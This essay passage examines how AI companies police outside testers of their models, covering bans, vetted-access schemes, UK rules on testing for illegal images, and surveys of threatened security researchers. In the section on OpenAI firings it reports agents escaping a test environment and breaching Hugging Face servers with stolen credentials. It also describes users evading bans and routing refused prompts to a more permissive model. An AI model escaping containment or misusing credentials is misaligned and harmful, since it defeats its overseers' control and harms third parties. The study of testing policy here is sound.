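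A company can't wait for a court while someone attacks its model. At the hearing, Geiger agreed that companies could keep suspending accounts and blocking unauthorized use, and asked only for protection from liability under Section 1201. Reed called this "post-fact liability protection that could be good, could be not" and doubted that the Copyright Office was the right body to grant it. The office later refused the exemption, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported. Reed's security argument gives a company good reason to block an unknown attacker at once, but much less reason to sue that person after learning that they caused no harm and reported the fault.

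Account suspensions are hard to fit into this compromise because they both stop the attack and punish the tester. Longpre and colleagues want companies to restore good-faith researchers' accounts on appeal. They admit that it is hard to tell these researchers from malicious users without notable costs to the developer, and that someone may have to review each case, either in advance or after an unfair suspension.

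In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was that companies give up this power. A company that can define good faith can also decide that embarrassing research doesn't qualify. Suspended testers may also have no way to appeal. In 2024 the group found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

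A company could argue that only its own staff can see the full record of what a user did, and that outside reviewers would need access to private data and details of its detection methods. It could also argue that the problem is discretion, and that a rule without exceptions would at least treat its critics and supporters alike. But the major developers do make exceptions, since they let some people test with permission.

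### Catching more of the hidden testers

Uniform enforcement still faces the objection that it removes open testers and leaves the hidden ones. Its defenders can reply that the company should catch more of the hidden ones. In the earlier worked model, the company punishes half of open testers but only a tenth of hidden ones, and privately motivated testers hide when the sanction is 15. A hidden test is worth 4 to them before any sanction, so hiding stops being worthwhile once their expected loss exceeds 4. That happens when the company catches more than about 27 percent of hidden testers (4 ÷ 15), which is still less than the half of open testers it punishes.

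That sanction also deters open testing, though, so a lower one of 10 works better. Everyone then gains 1 from testing openly (6 − 0.5 × 10). Privately motivated testers gain 4 − 10p from hiding, where p is the company's chance of catching them. If p is above 0.3, they gain more from testing openly, so all 100 people in the model do so. The company achieves this without treating open testers more leniently.

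This assumes that hidden testers face the full sanction when the company catches them. In practice they may lose only a throwaway account. If that loss reduces a privately motivated tester's benefit by 2 instead of 10, hiding still yields 2 even when the company catches every hidden tester, compared with 1 from testing openly. To deter hidden testing, the company has to identify the person behind the account and keep them out.

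Anthropic's experience suggests it is difficult to keep banned users out. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using to copy Claude, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A lone hobbyist would have fewer resources. Midjourney's bans did make it hard for Southen to return, but Southen was working openly.

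To do better, companies would need to know more about all their users. Anthropic says that safe access to dual-use biology, which can be used for good or harm, requires information about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate. It also says that enough data must be stored to identify misuse. Businesses that chose a service without data retention to protect confidential work would lose some of that protection. People with harmless reasons for using a pseudonym would have to identify themselves.

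More detection would also produce more false alarms. Suppose a service has a million users, including 1,000 hidden testers, and its detection system catches 30 percent of the testers while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 300 hidden testers and 999 other people, so more than three quarters of those flagged would be innocent. Companies have already banned people by mistake over reverse engineering. Even in a group that a company has reason to suspect, much of the work can be harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

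One company also cannot make hiding useless everywhere. The chikungunya platform's developers tested their software to make sure prompts Claude would reject went to a more permissive model. Enforcement can still reduce the harm when it pushes people elsewhere. The bird flu researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave mainly clerical help. But the scientists in the last three cases got much of what they asked for, because their requests looked like useful medical research. Anthropic concluded from those cases that filters were not enough, and that it could safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programs for trusted users.

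## The case for approved testers only

A company that can't judge people's motives from their prompts can still ask who they are before they start testing. Under this approach, called vetted access, the company keeps its general ban on attacking the model but gives advance permission to people or organizations it has checked.

Supporters can claim advantages over both rival positions. A company that knows about a test in advance is less likely to mistake the tester for an attacker, and can switch off filters that would get in the way. It also doesn't have to decide afterwards whether a stranger acted in good faith, when dangerous material may already have leaked. The five providers compared earlier wouldn't have to rewrite their terms, which already allow some testing with permission. But every unapproved test remains a violation, however careful the tester. Whether vetted access brings testing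 into the open therefore depends on how many testers companies approve, and on what conditions.

### How people get approval

Some of the vetting in 2026 applies to people who use AI for security work on other products. Anthropic's newest models have automated filters that react to cybersecurity requests. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when a filter flags a request in the programming tool Claude Code, an older model answers it and handles the rest of the session unless the user switches back. The filter's only input is the task, so it can't distinguish people examining their own 3D printer from people who want to break into someone else's.

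Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program can supply the missing context. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers. OpenAI has a similar route, Daybreak Blue, for verified defensive work. Neither company guarantees approval. Separate terms, compared earlier, govern attacks on the companies' own models.

OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, has a more explicit procedure for attacks on the models themselves. Its *Red Teaming* policy requires customers to email a description of their research, the models and providers they want to test, the kinds of attack they plan and a timeline. OpenRouter generally takes five business days to decide, and approval is at its discretion. Customers who go ahead without approval risk bans from a provider or from the whole platform. OpenRouter says approval lets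 it coordinate with the providers so they don't flag the account. The policy has no rule about publishing results, though a provider may have one.

Government testers are in a stronger position than academics, but they may need permission too. In the UK, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed a "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in the country's approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). Without those powers, the government depends on companies to give it access. In October, it had already proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms.

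### Testing for illegal images

A company's permission doesn't make a test legal when the test itself is a crime. In the UK it is illegal to make or possess child sexual abuse images, even computer-generated ones. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that developers and child protection groups therefore can't test directly whether a model will produce such images, and that most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

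Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense against prosecution. The defense could cover testing whether a tool can produce prohibited material and investigating whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The listed offenses include possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults.

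Testers can't use this defense yet. The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but Parliament has to approve the regulations, and the minister then has to authorize each tester. By early December there was no public sign that the government had made any regulations.

The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers, and AISI expects "a small number of organisations" to qualify. According to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* from November 2025, the minister could impose conditions, charge fees and suspend or withdraw an authorization. Testers who broke the conditions could be fined under a new criminal offense. Parliament would have no say over individual authorizations.

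The conditions are not yet settled. AISI and the Home Office plan to consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics on how to keep the images from leaking and protect the researchers' wellbeing. Testers will presumably be able to publish failure rates but not the images.

Illegal images are probably the best case for allowing only approved testers. The test produces the harmful material even if the tester never shows it to anyone, and offenders would have an obvious reason to call themselves researchers. But approval may achieve little even here if companies don't want to be approved. A speaker in the House of Lords, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*, objected that the measure was "permission, not obligation", and wanted to make risk assessment mandatory and require companies to mitigate risks within 14 days. A developer that would rather not know what its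 model can produce doesn't have to apply, and an independent tester with doubts about that developer may not qualify.

### What happened when researchers asked

The best experiment on asking permission comes from ordinary security research. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) reports how 75 companies responded when four researchers asked for permission to test a product the team had picked from each, such as a printer, a tablet or a smart toy. The companies made consumer electronics and software, and ranged from start-ups to some of the largest firms in the United States.

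Two of the four researchers were university faculty. The other two were independent, one in the United States and one in the European Union. All had established reputations and wrote from their normal email accounts, usually to a technical manager. If a company didn't answer, the academics and the European researcher sent a registered letter to its legal department. The American independent chose not to.

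Thirty-six companies replied, four of them only after a letter. Fifteen agreed, five refused, and ten seemed willing to talk but never gave a definite answer. The team ended the other six exchanges, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the team had decided to communicate only in writing, partly to keep the exchanges comparable. An ordinary applicant would have taken the call, so the experiment may understate how many companies would have agreed.

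Only two of the 15 companies that agreed set no conditions. Twelve asked for advance warning of the results, and one of these wanted at least 60 days' written notice before publication. Four wanted editorial control over the report. Two required a confidentiality agreement, which could oblige the researcher to disclose the tools and techniques used. Some companies answered the same day, but one approval took eight months.

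Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then compared academics with independents. They left out 16 companies that had received only emails and never replied, because the team couldn't be sure that anyone had read the request. They also left out the six exchanges that the team had ended. (The paper gives this number as ten in one place, but only six fits its final total of 53.)

| | Academics | Independents |
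|---|---|---|
| Companies asked | 38 | 37 |
| Left out because nobody confirmed delivery | 0 | 16 |
| Left out because the team ended the exchange | 5 | 1 |
| Companies in the analysis | 33 | 20 |
| Permission granted | 13 | 2 |
| Share of companies in the analysis | 39% | 10% |
| Share of all companies asked | 34% | 5% |

The gap is about 29 percentage points with or without the exclusions. If affiliation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.028).

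That calculation treats the 53 requests as independent of one another, but only four people made them. The American independent researcher sent no letters, so the analysis left out every company that ignored this person. At least 17 of the 20 remaining requests from independents must therefore have come from the European researcher, and companies may have reacted to that person's reputation or foreign address rather than the lack of a university. Also, 15 of the 33 companies the academics wrote to happened to have a vulnerability disclosure policy (published rules for testing products and reporting faults), compared with three of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy were somewhat more likely to agree. The experiment is reasonable evidence that academics got better treatment, but it can't show how much of the gap was due to their affiliation.

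Three other researchers, two academics and one independent, were willing to take part at first but then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies. Asking permission seemed risky to those two, even though a refusal would not have harmed them directly.

The approval rates aren't a reliable forecast for AI companies. Of the 53 companies in the analysis, 35 had no disclosure policy, and many may never have received such a request. OpenRouter, by contrast, has a procedure and a target of about a week. But AI testers need permission more. Someone who buys a printer can take it apart at home whatever the manufacturer replies, whereas a chatbot runs on the company's computers, where the company can watch the test and stop it.

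The companies' incentives are more likely to carry over. A company with no duty to reply loses little by ignoring a stranger, and if it agrees, it can ask for control over the results in return.

### Who gets in, and when

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues described a system of "legal haves and have-nots". They suspected that companies favor academics because universities can defend their staff in court, because threatening a university looks bad, and because companies want to recruit its students. Companies may also expect academics to be more willing to coordinate publication. The last reason relates to safety, but the others mostly reflect the applicant's bargaining power. Longpre and colleagues had a similar impression of AI in 2024, that knowing people at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programs.

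Favoritism also affects the share of testing that stays hidden. In the earlier worked model, a sanction of 15 makes all 70 academics stop testing, while the 30 privately motivated testers continue in secret. Suppose the company offers approval, which removes the sanction, and accepts 39 percent of academics. An approved academic gets 6 from testing openly, so all 70 apply and about 27 resume. If the 30 privately motivated testers stay hidden, their share of all tests falls from 100 percent to just over half.

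Those 30 could apply too. Approval would be worth 6 to them, compared with 2.5 from hiding. But applying tells the company who they are, so if it turns them down, they become easier to catch. Suppose that their risk of punishment after a refusal rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Hiding would then be worth only 1 (5 − 1 − 0.2 × 15). If a is the chance of approval, the expected payoff from applying is:

6a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 5a

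This is more than 2.5 only if a is above 0.3. Privately motivated testers with the academics' 39 percent chance of acceptance would apply, for an expected payoff of 2.95. Those with the independents' 10 percent chance would expect only 1.5 from applying, so they would stay hidden. In this example, a scheme that favors people affiliated with institutions fails to attract the testers most inclined to hide. The company could change that by accepting more independents, or by promising not to use a failed application against the person who made it.

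Slow replies matter more for AI than they did for printers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was available by early September 2026, and Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. A researcher who waited eight months for approval might get permission to study a model that few people still used. Even five business days is a long time for someone who thinks a chatbot is giving dangerous advice now. The delay may be acceptable for a planned study, but it discourages people from following up a fault they find by accident.

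### Independence after approval

Once a company knows the research plan, it can prepare for the test. It might fix the model's responses to the prompts a tester plans to use without fixing the underlying fault. It can also approve people who seem unlikely to embarrass it. Stanford HAI argues that outside research exists so that AI companies don't "grade their own homework". In July 2023 many of these companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but in early 2025 Stanford HAI judged that they had kept the promise unevenly.

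Requiring sixty days' notice before publication is easier to justify than giving the company editorial control. Notice gives the company time to repair a fault before attackers read about it, and the researcher can still publish. Editorial control lets the company remove a conclusion it dislikes or block the paper. In the worked model, an academic whose paper never appears gets a payoff of 2 from an approved test instead of 6. That is still better than stopping, so the academic might accept the condition, and the company would learn about the fault without users finding out. Vetted access can therefore reduce hidden testing, in the sense of tests that nobody discloses, without the public learning much more.

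Under a safe harbor, researchers could test a system without the company choosing them first. An approval scheme could keep some of that independence if the company checked only identity and safety precautions and left the conclusions to the researcher. Someone outside the company could also decide who qualifies, as the UK plans for tests involving illegal images, although a minister making that decision may also prefer some testers over others.

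### The firings at OpenAI

Approved outsiders also depend on what a company's own staff tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around 1 October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation, and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

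Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang reports a different reason, her access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety" over its near-term corporate interests, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. In a joint letter of 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

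OpenAI rejects this version. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a company statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan reports that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but it didn't disclose the details or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

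The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss safety researchers who mishandle confidential information, and it may be unable to discuss the details. But OpenAI hasn't described any specific violation that outsiders could check, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal.

If OpenAI is right, its staff can speak to an approved evaluator as long as they follow the rules on sensitive information, but if Korbak is right, even an employee assigned to do so can lose their job over how they do it. In both cases, METR's permission to investigate did not protect the employee who spoke with it. Staff who are unsure what they may share have a reason to share less, and without their help an evaluator may not know which records to ask for.

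The fired researchers said current employees were already "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. Neither the letter nor the news reports show that OpenAI had done either. A written rule on what staff may tell an approved evaluator would make such disputes easier to judge, but employees would still need protection if the company accused them of breaking it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists whistleblower protection as another of the UK's ten gaps.

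## Do threatened researchers stop, hide or carry on?

Most of the evidence on how researchers respond to threats comes from security research, because companies were threatening security researchers long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. No survey or interview study has set out to count how many researchers carried on openly, stopped, hid or moved elsewhere, but many of the answers in existing studies fit one of these categories.

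### Legal threats and published work

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports the most recent survey, which ran from 20 December 2025 to 18 January 2026. The 112 respondents were 90 researchers and 22 journalists who work on cybersecurity. Doe and Whittaker are journalists too, and by mid-January one of them had received a legal threat and the other had suffered a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic. They advertised the survey on their own sites and on social media as a survey about threats, so people with a threat to report had more reason to answer.

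Doe and Whittaker give two figures for legal threats that seem to conflict. They write that 69 percent of respondents or their employers had received one, but also that about half of respondents had. The percentages for each profession explain the difference, because they imply that 47 researchers and 12 journalists had received a legal threat. Those 59 people are 53 percent of the whole sample, but 69 percent of the 86 people who had reported a threat of any kind. Apparently only those 86 were asked the detailed questions, which fits with Doe and Whittaker giving 86 as the base for threats from criminals.

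| | Researchers | Journalists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 90 | 22 | 112 |
| Received any threat | 68 | 18 | 86 |
| Received a legal threat | 47 | 12 | 59 |
| Legal threat, share of all respondents | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Legal threat, share of those with any threat | 69% | 67% | 69% |

Most of these threats did not involve a lawsuit. Of the 59 people, 79 percent had received an email, a call or some other indirect threat, 69 percent had received a formal demand such as a lawyer's letter, and 8 percent, about five people, reported a lawsuit.

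About 63 percent of those who received a legal threat did not retract or change their work, so they carried on openly, at least with the work in dispute. This group could include researchers who left a report online but never tested the company involved again. The other 37 percent, about 22 people, are harder to classify because a single survey question covered both retracting and changing work. They may have withdrawn a whole report, deleted a product's name or corrected a mistake.

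Employers made some of these decisions. One researcher who delayed publication told Doe and Whittaker that the company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation". Other people backed down because they had no employer or lawyer to defend them. One media outlet retracted a story to avoid having to reveal a source in court.

Threats from criminals led researchers to change their findings less often than legal threats did. Among researchers threatened by a criminal, 85 percent left their findings unchanged, even though some had received death threats. The comparison is rough because the 63 percent for legal threats includes journalists, and many people had received both kinds of threat. But the difference makes sense if researchers respond to how credible a threat is. Of the 25 people who reported a threat of violence, only six thought it credible, whereas a company that threatens to sue usually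 can.

Some researchers hid their identity. One who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." This person still submits findings, so somebody may fix the faults. Others published under their organization's name. In the survey, 26 percent of the researchers said their published work didn't carry their name, but they weren't asked why, and a security firm may routinely sign its reports as a company.

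Researchers may also hide before anyone threatens them. Some of the people who had never been threatened thought this was because they had stayed anonymous. Others had done nearly the opposite, and thought they had avoided trouble by trying every possible way to reach the company before publishing.

Of the 112 respondents, 49 (44 percent) said that fear of threats had affected their work. The question covered threats from criminals as well as companies, and it didn't define "affected". For a time, one organization refused to mention a particular gang in public because it feared for its staff and their families. The share whose work was affected by fear of legal action is therefore at most 44 percent in this sample, and probably lower.

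### Targets avoided and flaws unreported

Asking about retractions doesn't reveal projects that never started. In an earlier round of exemptions to Section 1201, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that there was very little evidence that the law deterred researchers from good-faith testing. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on asking permission, surveyed researchers partly to answer this objection.

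The survey team took names from the public archives of mailing lists about software vulnerabilities, invited 1,369 people and got 110 usable responses. To avoid leading people toward legal complaints, the team mixed one statement about legal concerns with four about other reasons for not studying a target: the product wasn't popular, the project would take too long, or the researcher lacked data or computing equipment. Respondents rated each statement on a slider from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

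More than 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this statement as with the other four on average (p = 0.034), and 14 percent strongly agreed with it alone. However, 40 people strongly disagreed with it, also slightly more than the average for the other four. Legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others.

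In Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' sample, 22 percent had received a legal threat, compared with 52 percent of Doe and Whittaker's researchers. Threats may have become more common between the two studies, but the invitations also differed. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked for help with a study of the "challenges" that researchers face and didn't mention threats. Of the 24 people who had received a threat, 12 strongly agreed that they had avoided a target over legal concerns, and seven strongly disagreed.

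About half of the respondents had feared legal action at some point. Just over half of them, roughly a quarter of all respondents, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. More than 15 described giving up on targets. Some withheld finished work even from the company concerned, including one who "sat on a vuln for a decade" and another who destroyed their notes. Several released their findings anonymously, in one case through a journalist.

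No other survey comes closer to counting how many researchers stopped and how many hid their work, and in this one stopping was the more common answer. This fits a selection effect better than a mass move underground. But the numbers are small and come from voluntary comments, and people who still test in secret may be less willing to say so than people who gave up.

Threats sometimes backfired. One researcher decided a threat was meant to scare them into silence and "did the exact opposite". Others compromised, for instance by removing the product's name, and one now always gets written consent before starting.

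Researchers who find a security flaw usually report it. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes a survey of 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. NTIA, a US government agency, had brought together the companies, researchers and civil liberties groups that ran the survey. Sixty percent of the respondents gave the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate before disclosing a flaw. Yet 92 percent said they typically coordinated disclosure with the company or a third party, while 4 percent typically went straight to the public and 4 percent typically revealed nothing.

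If everyone answered both questions, about 248 people were worried about legal action and about 17 usually kept quiet. Even if all 17 kept quiet because they feared legal action, they would be about 7 percent of the worried researchers. NTIA concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might make researchers depart from their usual practice.

The survey asked people to choose the one answer that best described their usual behavior, so a researcher who reported nine flaws and kept quiet about the tenth would count as someone who coordinates. The tenth could well be the most serious, if it was the one most likely to anger a company.

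The NTIA figures also suggest that delay leads more researchers to bypass the company than the law does. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because a deadline passed without a response, and another 20 percent had considered it. Fourteen percent preferred to remain anonymous, but they were answering a question about what they expected in return for a report, so some may have told the company who they were and only declined public credit.

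### How researchers protect themselves

Interviews give a better idea of how some researchers hide and how others protect themselves by being open. In 2018 Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, published interviews with 20 security researchers. Half were academics, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018).

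Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* says that some of the 20 researchers reported flaws through intermediaries and some withheld public disclosure. An intermediary can deliver the report without giving the company the researcher's name, so this kind of hiding does little harm to users. Withholding publication leaves users uninformed, although the company may still know about the flaw.

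Researchers who scanned networks, by contrast, attached information to their scanning equipment that identified them and explained the scan's purpose to anyone who noticed it. They also collected as little data as possible, or none. Legal risk can therefore make some testing more open, at least when researchers expect the people they test to respond reasonably to an explanation.

The interviewees also avoided some work for ethical and technical reasons, so fear of legal action isn't always why a project is abandoned. Some worried that their findings might harm society or particular groups, and some wouldn't release their tools.

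The article by Pisaniello and colleagues that described stockpiling draws on a larger set of interviews. *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) reports those interviews, which were with 36 researchers and covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades. The advocacy project disclose.io summarizes the study in *Above the Parapets*. One researcher said of giving in to pressure, "I just bowed and pulled the talk". Three researchers described approaches like the offer of life-changing money for a stockpile, though anyone who had accepted one would have had good reason not to mention it.

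Some participants published anonymously or disclosed through an intermediary. Others changed how they worked by avoiding contracts, using data that was already public or considering which country's law applied. These changes are a mild form of displacement, because the research continues openly but on less risky material. One respondent to the 2017 survey treated location as a defense and invited companies to sue "a private person in Russia".

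The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that their participants' experiences are too varied to compare numerically. Park asked for volunteers with experience of legal risk, which is a sensible way to learn what that experience is like but leaves out people who never had it.

### Before and after China's reporting rules

In 2021 China changed its rules on software vulnerabilities, creating a natural experiment. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, counted reports from Chinese companies before and after the change.

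China's rules require companies that provide network products to send details of a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. They also forbid publishing the vulnerability before a fix is available. According to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*, researchers may not publish code that demonstrates an attack or exaggerate how severe a flaw is. Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity* notes that the rules are less clear about what private researchers must report. The rules did not forbid Chinese researchers from telling Microsoft or Apple about a flaw, but a cautious researcher might have held back while the limits were uncertain.

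An early case gave researchers in China reason to worry. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at Alibaba Cloud, followed normal practice by privately reporting a severe flaw in Log4j to the foundation that maintains it. Log4j is a free program used in millions of systems. A month later China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had been slow to tell the ministry about the flaw. Scott and colleagues couldn't establish whether the ministry had relied on the new rules or on the terms of the partnership.

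To look for a wider effect, Scott and colleagues collected about 24,000 public records of flaws from Microsoft, Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. These records often credit the person or company that reported the flaw, and the researchers matched the companies to countries. They checked for a change at three dates: July 2020, when a draft of the reporting requirement became public; July 2021, when the government published the rules; and September 2021, when the rules took effect.

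Such data would look different under each of the four responses. If researchers carried on, little would change. If they stopped, credits to Chinese companies would fall and nothing would replace them. If they hid their names, those credits would fall but uncredited reports would rise. If they moved their work elsewhere, credits would fall at one company and rise at another.

Scott and colleagues found very little change overall in how often companies credited Chinese researchers, according to SC Media's *Stats say Chinese researchers are not deterred by China's vulnerability law*. They found no significant change at Apple or VMware at any of the dates they examined. Red Hat's Chinese credits had dropped in April 2017, long before the rules, and began to recover in August 2020. F5 had never credited a Chinese company.

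Microsoft was the exception. Its credits to Chinese companies fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. Scott and colleagues used the earlier trend and other countries' reports to estimate that there would otherwise have been about 27 such credits a month over the next 20 months. The actual average was about 11, an estimated fall of 61 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 86 percent. Reports that credited individuals, companies of unknown nationality or nobody rose by a similar amount over the same period.

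The Chinese rules don't seem to explain the fall, although it looks like a sign of researchers hiding their names. It came 14 months before the rules took effect, and fear of Chinese law should have reduced reports to Apple as well. One security firm, Qihoo 360, accounts for nearly all of the fall.

| Company credited by Microsoft | Reports before July 2020 | Reports from July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
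| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All other Chinese companies | 154 | 200 |
| Total | 1,090 | 230 |

The two periods differ in length, so the table can't show rates, but the companies clearly differed. Qihoo 360 almost stopped reporting, while the smaller companies together reported more than before. Baidu's and Alibaba's reports had already largely stopped around early 2019, and Tencent's continued for a few months after July 2020.

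On 5 June 2020 the US Department of Commerce had put Qihoo 360 on its Entity List, which imposes trade restrictions on foreign organizations. Scott and colleagues consider this the more likely cause. They also examined Microsoft's 2020 cuts to its bug bounties, but the July cut came ten days after the monthly update in which Qihoo's credits collapsed. Other companies also kept reporting the type of flaw that had made up three quarters of Qihoo's recent work.

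Scott and colleagues suggest that uncredited reports may have risen because Microsoft still had a backlog of flaws from Qihoo and chose not to name the source. The increase lasted about five months, and then total reports to Microsoft declined. If this account is right, a trade restriction first hid where some reports came from and then reduced their number. At least one Qihoo researcher was still finding flaws in VMware products in August 2022, so some of the company's work may have continued elsewhere.

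The Chinese rules could still have had an effect that the study missed. The Microsoft estimate covers only about six months after they came into force, and companies often publish a flaw long after someone reports it. A later Atlantic Council report found that a voluntary database run by the Chinese government published fewer vulnerabilities after the rules took effect and stopped adding entries on industrial control systems in 2022. The report suggested that mandatory reporting to the ministry was undercutting the voluntary database. If so, researchers may have found as many flaws as before but reported them where the public couldn't see them.

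The result also doesn't carry over easily to companies that ban testers. China's rules penalize people for telling the government too little or the public too early. A researcher could follow those rules and keep testing under a real name, which isn't possible when a company's rules forbid the testing itself.

### Who is missing from the surveys

A survey of working researchers can't easily reach those who have left the field. In Doe and Whittaker's sample, 94 percent of the researchers had at least three years' experience, and 62 percent had seven or more. A student who received a lawyer's letter in the first year and switched to another subject probably wouldn't read a cybersecurity newsletter or answer its survey.

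Suppose, for illustration, that companies threaten 200 researchers, of whom 100 carry on openly, 60 quit and 40 hide. A survey that reaches half of those who carry on, a tenth of those who quit and a quarter of those who hide would have 50, 6 and 10 respondents from each group. About 76 percent of the respondents would have carried on openly, compared with only half of all the threatened researchers. Doe and Whittaker's 63 percent could be too high for the same reason.

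People who have been threatened are also more likely to answer a survey about threats, which makes threats look more common than they are. Doe and Whittaker expected this and were somewhat surprised that 23 percent of their respondents had never received one. The two biases don't cancel out, because one inflates the number of threats and the other hides some of the damage they do.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited people from a list, which is better than using an open link, but they built the list from participants in public mailing lists, where a researcher who never discloses anything is unlikely to appear. Only 8 percent of those invited gave usable answers. About 42 people said legal concerns had led them to avoid a target. The share among everyone invited would be 3 percent if none of the rest had avoided a target for that reason, and 95 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme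 is believable, but the responses alone can't narrow the range.

Public records of threats have a similar gap. *Legal Threats*, a log kept by the website attrition.org, records that Gianni Gnesa withdrew a conference talk about surveillance cameras in October 2015 after one of three vendors threatened legal action. Gnesa had already privately told the vendor about the flaws. The log can include this case because the talk was on a conference schedule. If Gnesa had dropped the project a month into the research, there would probably be no entry.

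### Why fear is a poor guide to behavior

Researchers' fear of legal action may be a poor guide to what they did. In the 2017 survey, 31 percent of those who had feared legal action disagreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target, while a quarter of those who had not feared it said such concerns had kept them away from one. People in the second group may have misread a question, but their answers can both be true, because someone who avoids every company with a reputation for suing has little to fear.

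Doe and Whittaker found that people who rated their concern about a legal threat between 1 and 5 tended not to retract, while those who rated it between 6 and 10 were divided. But the scale partly measured the behavior it was supposed to predict, because the questionnaire defined a score of 10 as "So concerned that I stopped work".

Most of the questions asked whether something had *ever* happened, which also distorts the results. A researcher who avoided one target in 20 years gives the same answer as one who avoids a target every month, and the share who say yes tends to rise with experience even if the risk stays the same. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues add that people may drop a project for several reasons at once and be unable to separate them afterwards. Respondents who want the law to change also have some incentive to emphasize legal reasons.

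Counting reports avoids relying on people's memories, but it doesn't show why the number changes, as with the fall in credits in the Microsoft data. A stronger study would follow a group of researchers from before any threat, record both their named and anonymous reports, and compare those who receive a threat with similar people who don't. It would also need to record why they test, because the worked model predicts that academics will stop and privately motivated testers will hide, and none of these studies compares people by motive. The closest is Doe and Whittaker's comparison of employed and self-employed researchers, which found no significant difference in whether they had consulted a lawyer after a legal threat.

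## What AI testers did after bans

The evidence on AI testers consists of individual cases that journalists or the testers themselves reported. The artist Reid Southen's dispute with Midjourney is one of the oldest and the easiest to follow step by step.

### Southen and Midjourney

Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*, tried an early release of Midjourney's version 6 in December 2023. He found that short prompts about a film could produce near copies of its frames, and he posted the results on X. Marcus, who later collaborated with him, wrote the next day that Midjourney had revoked Southen's access and wiped his history. Southen told VentureBeat that the ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posts.

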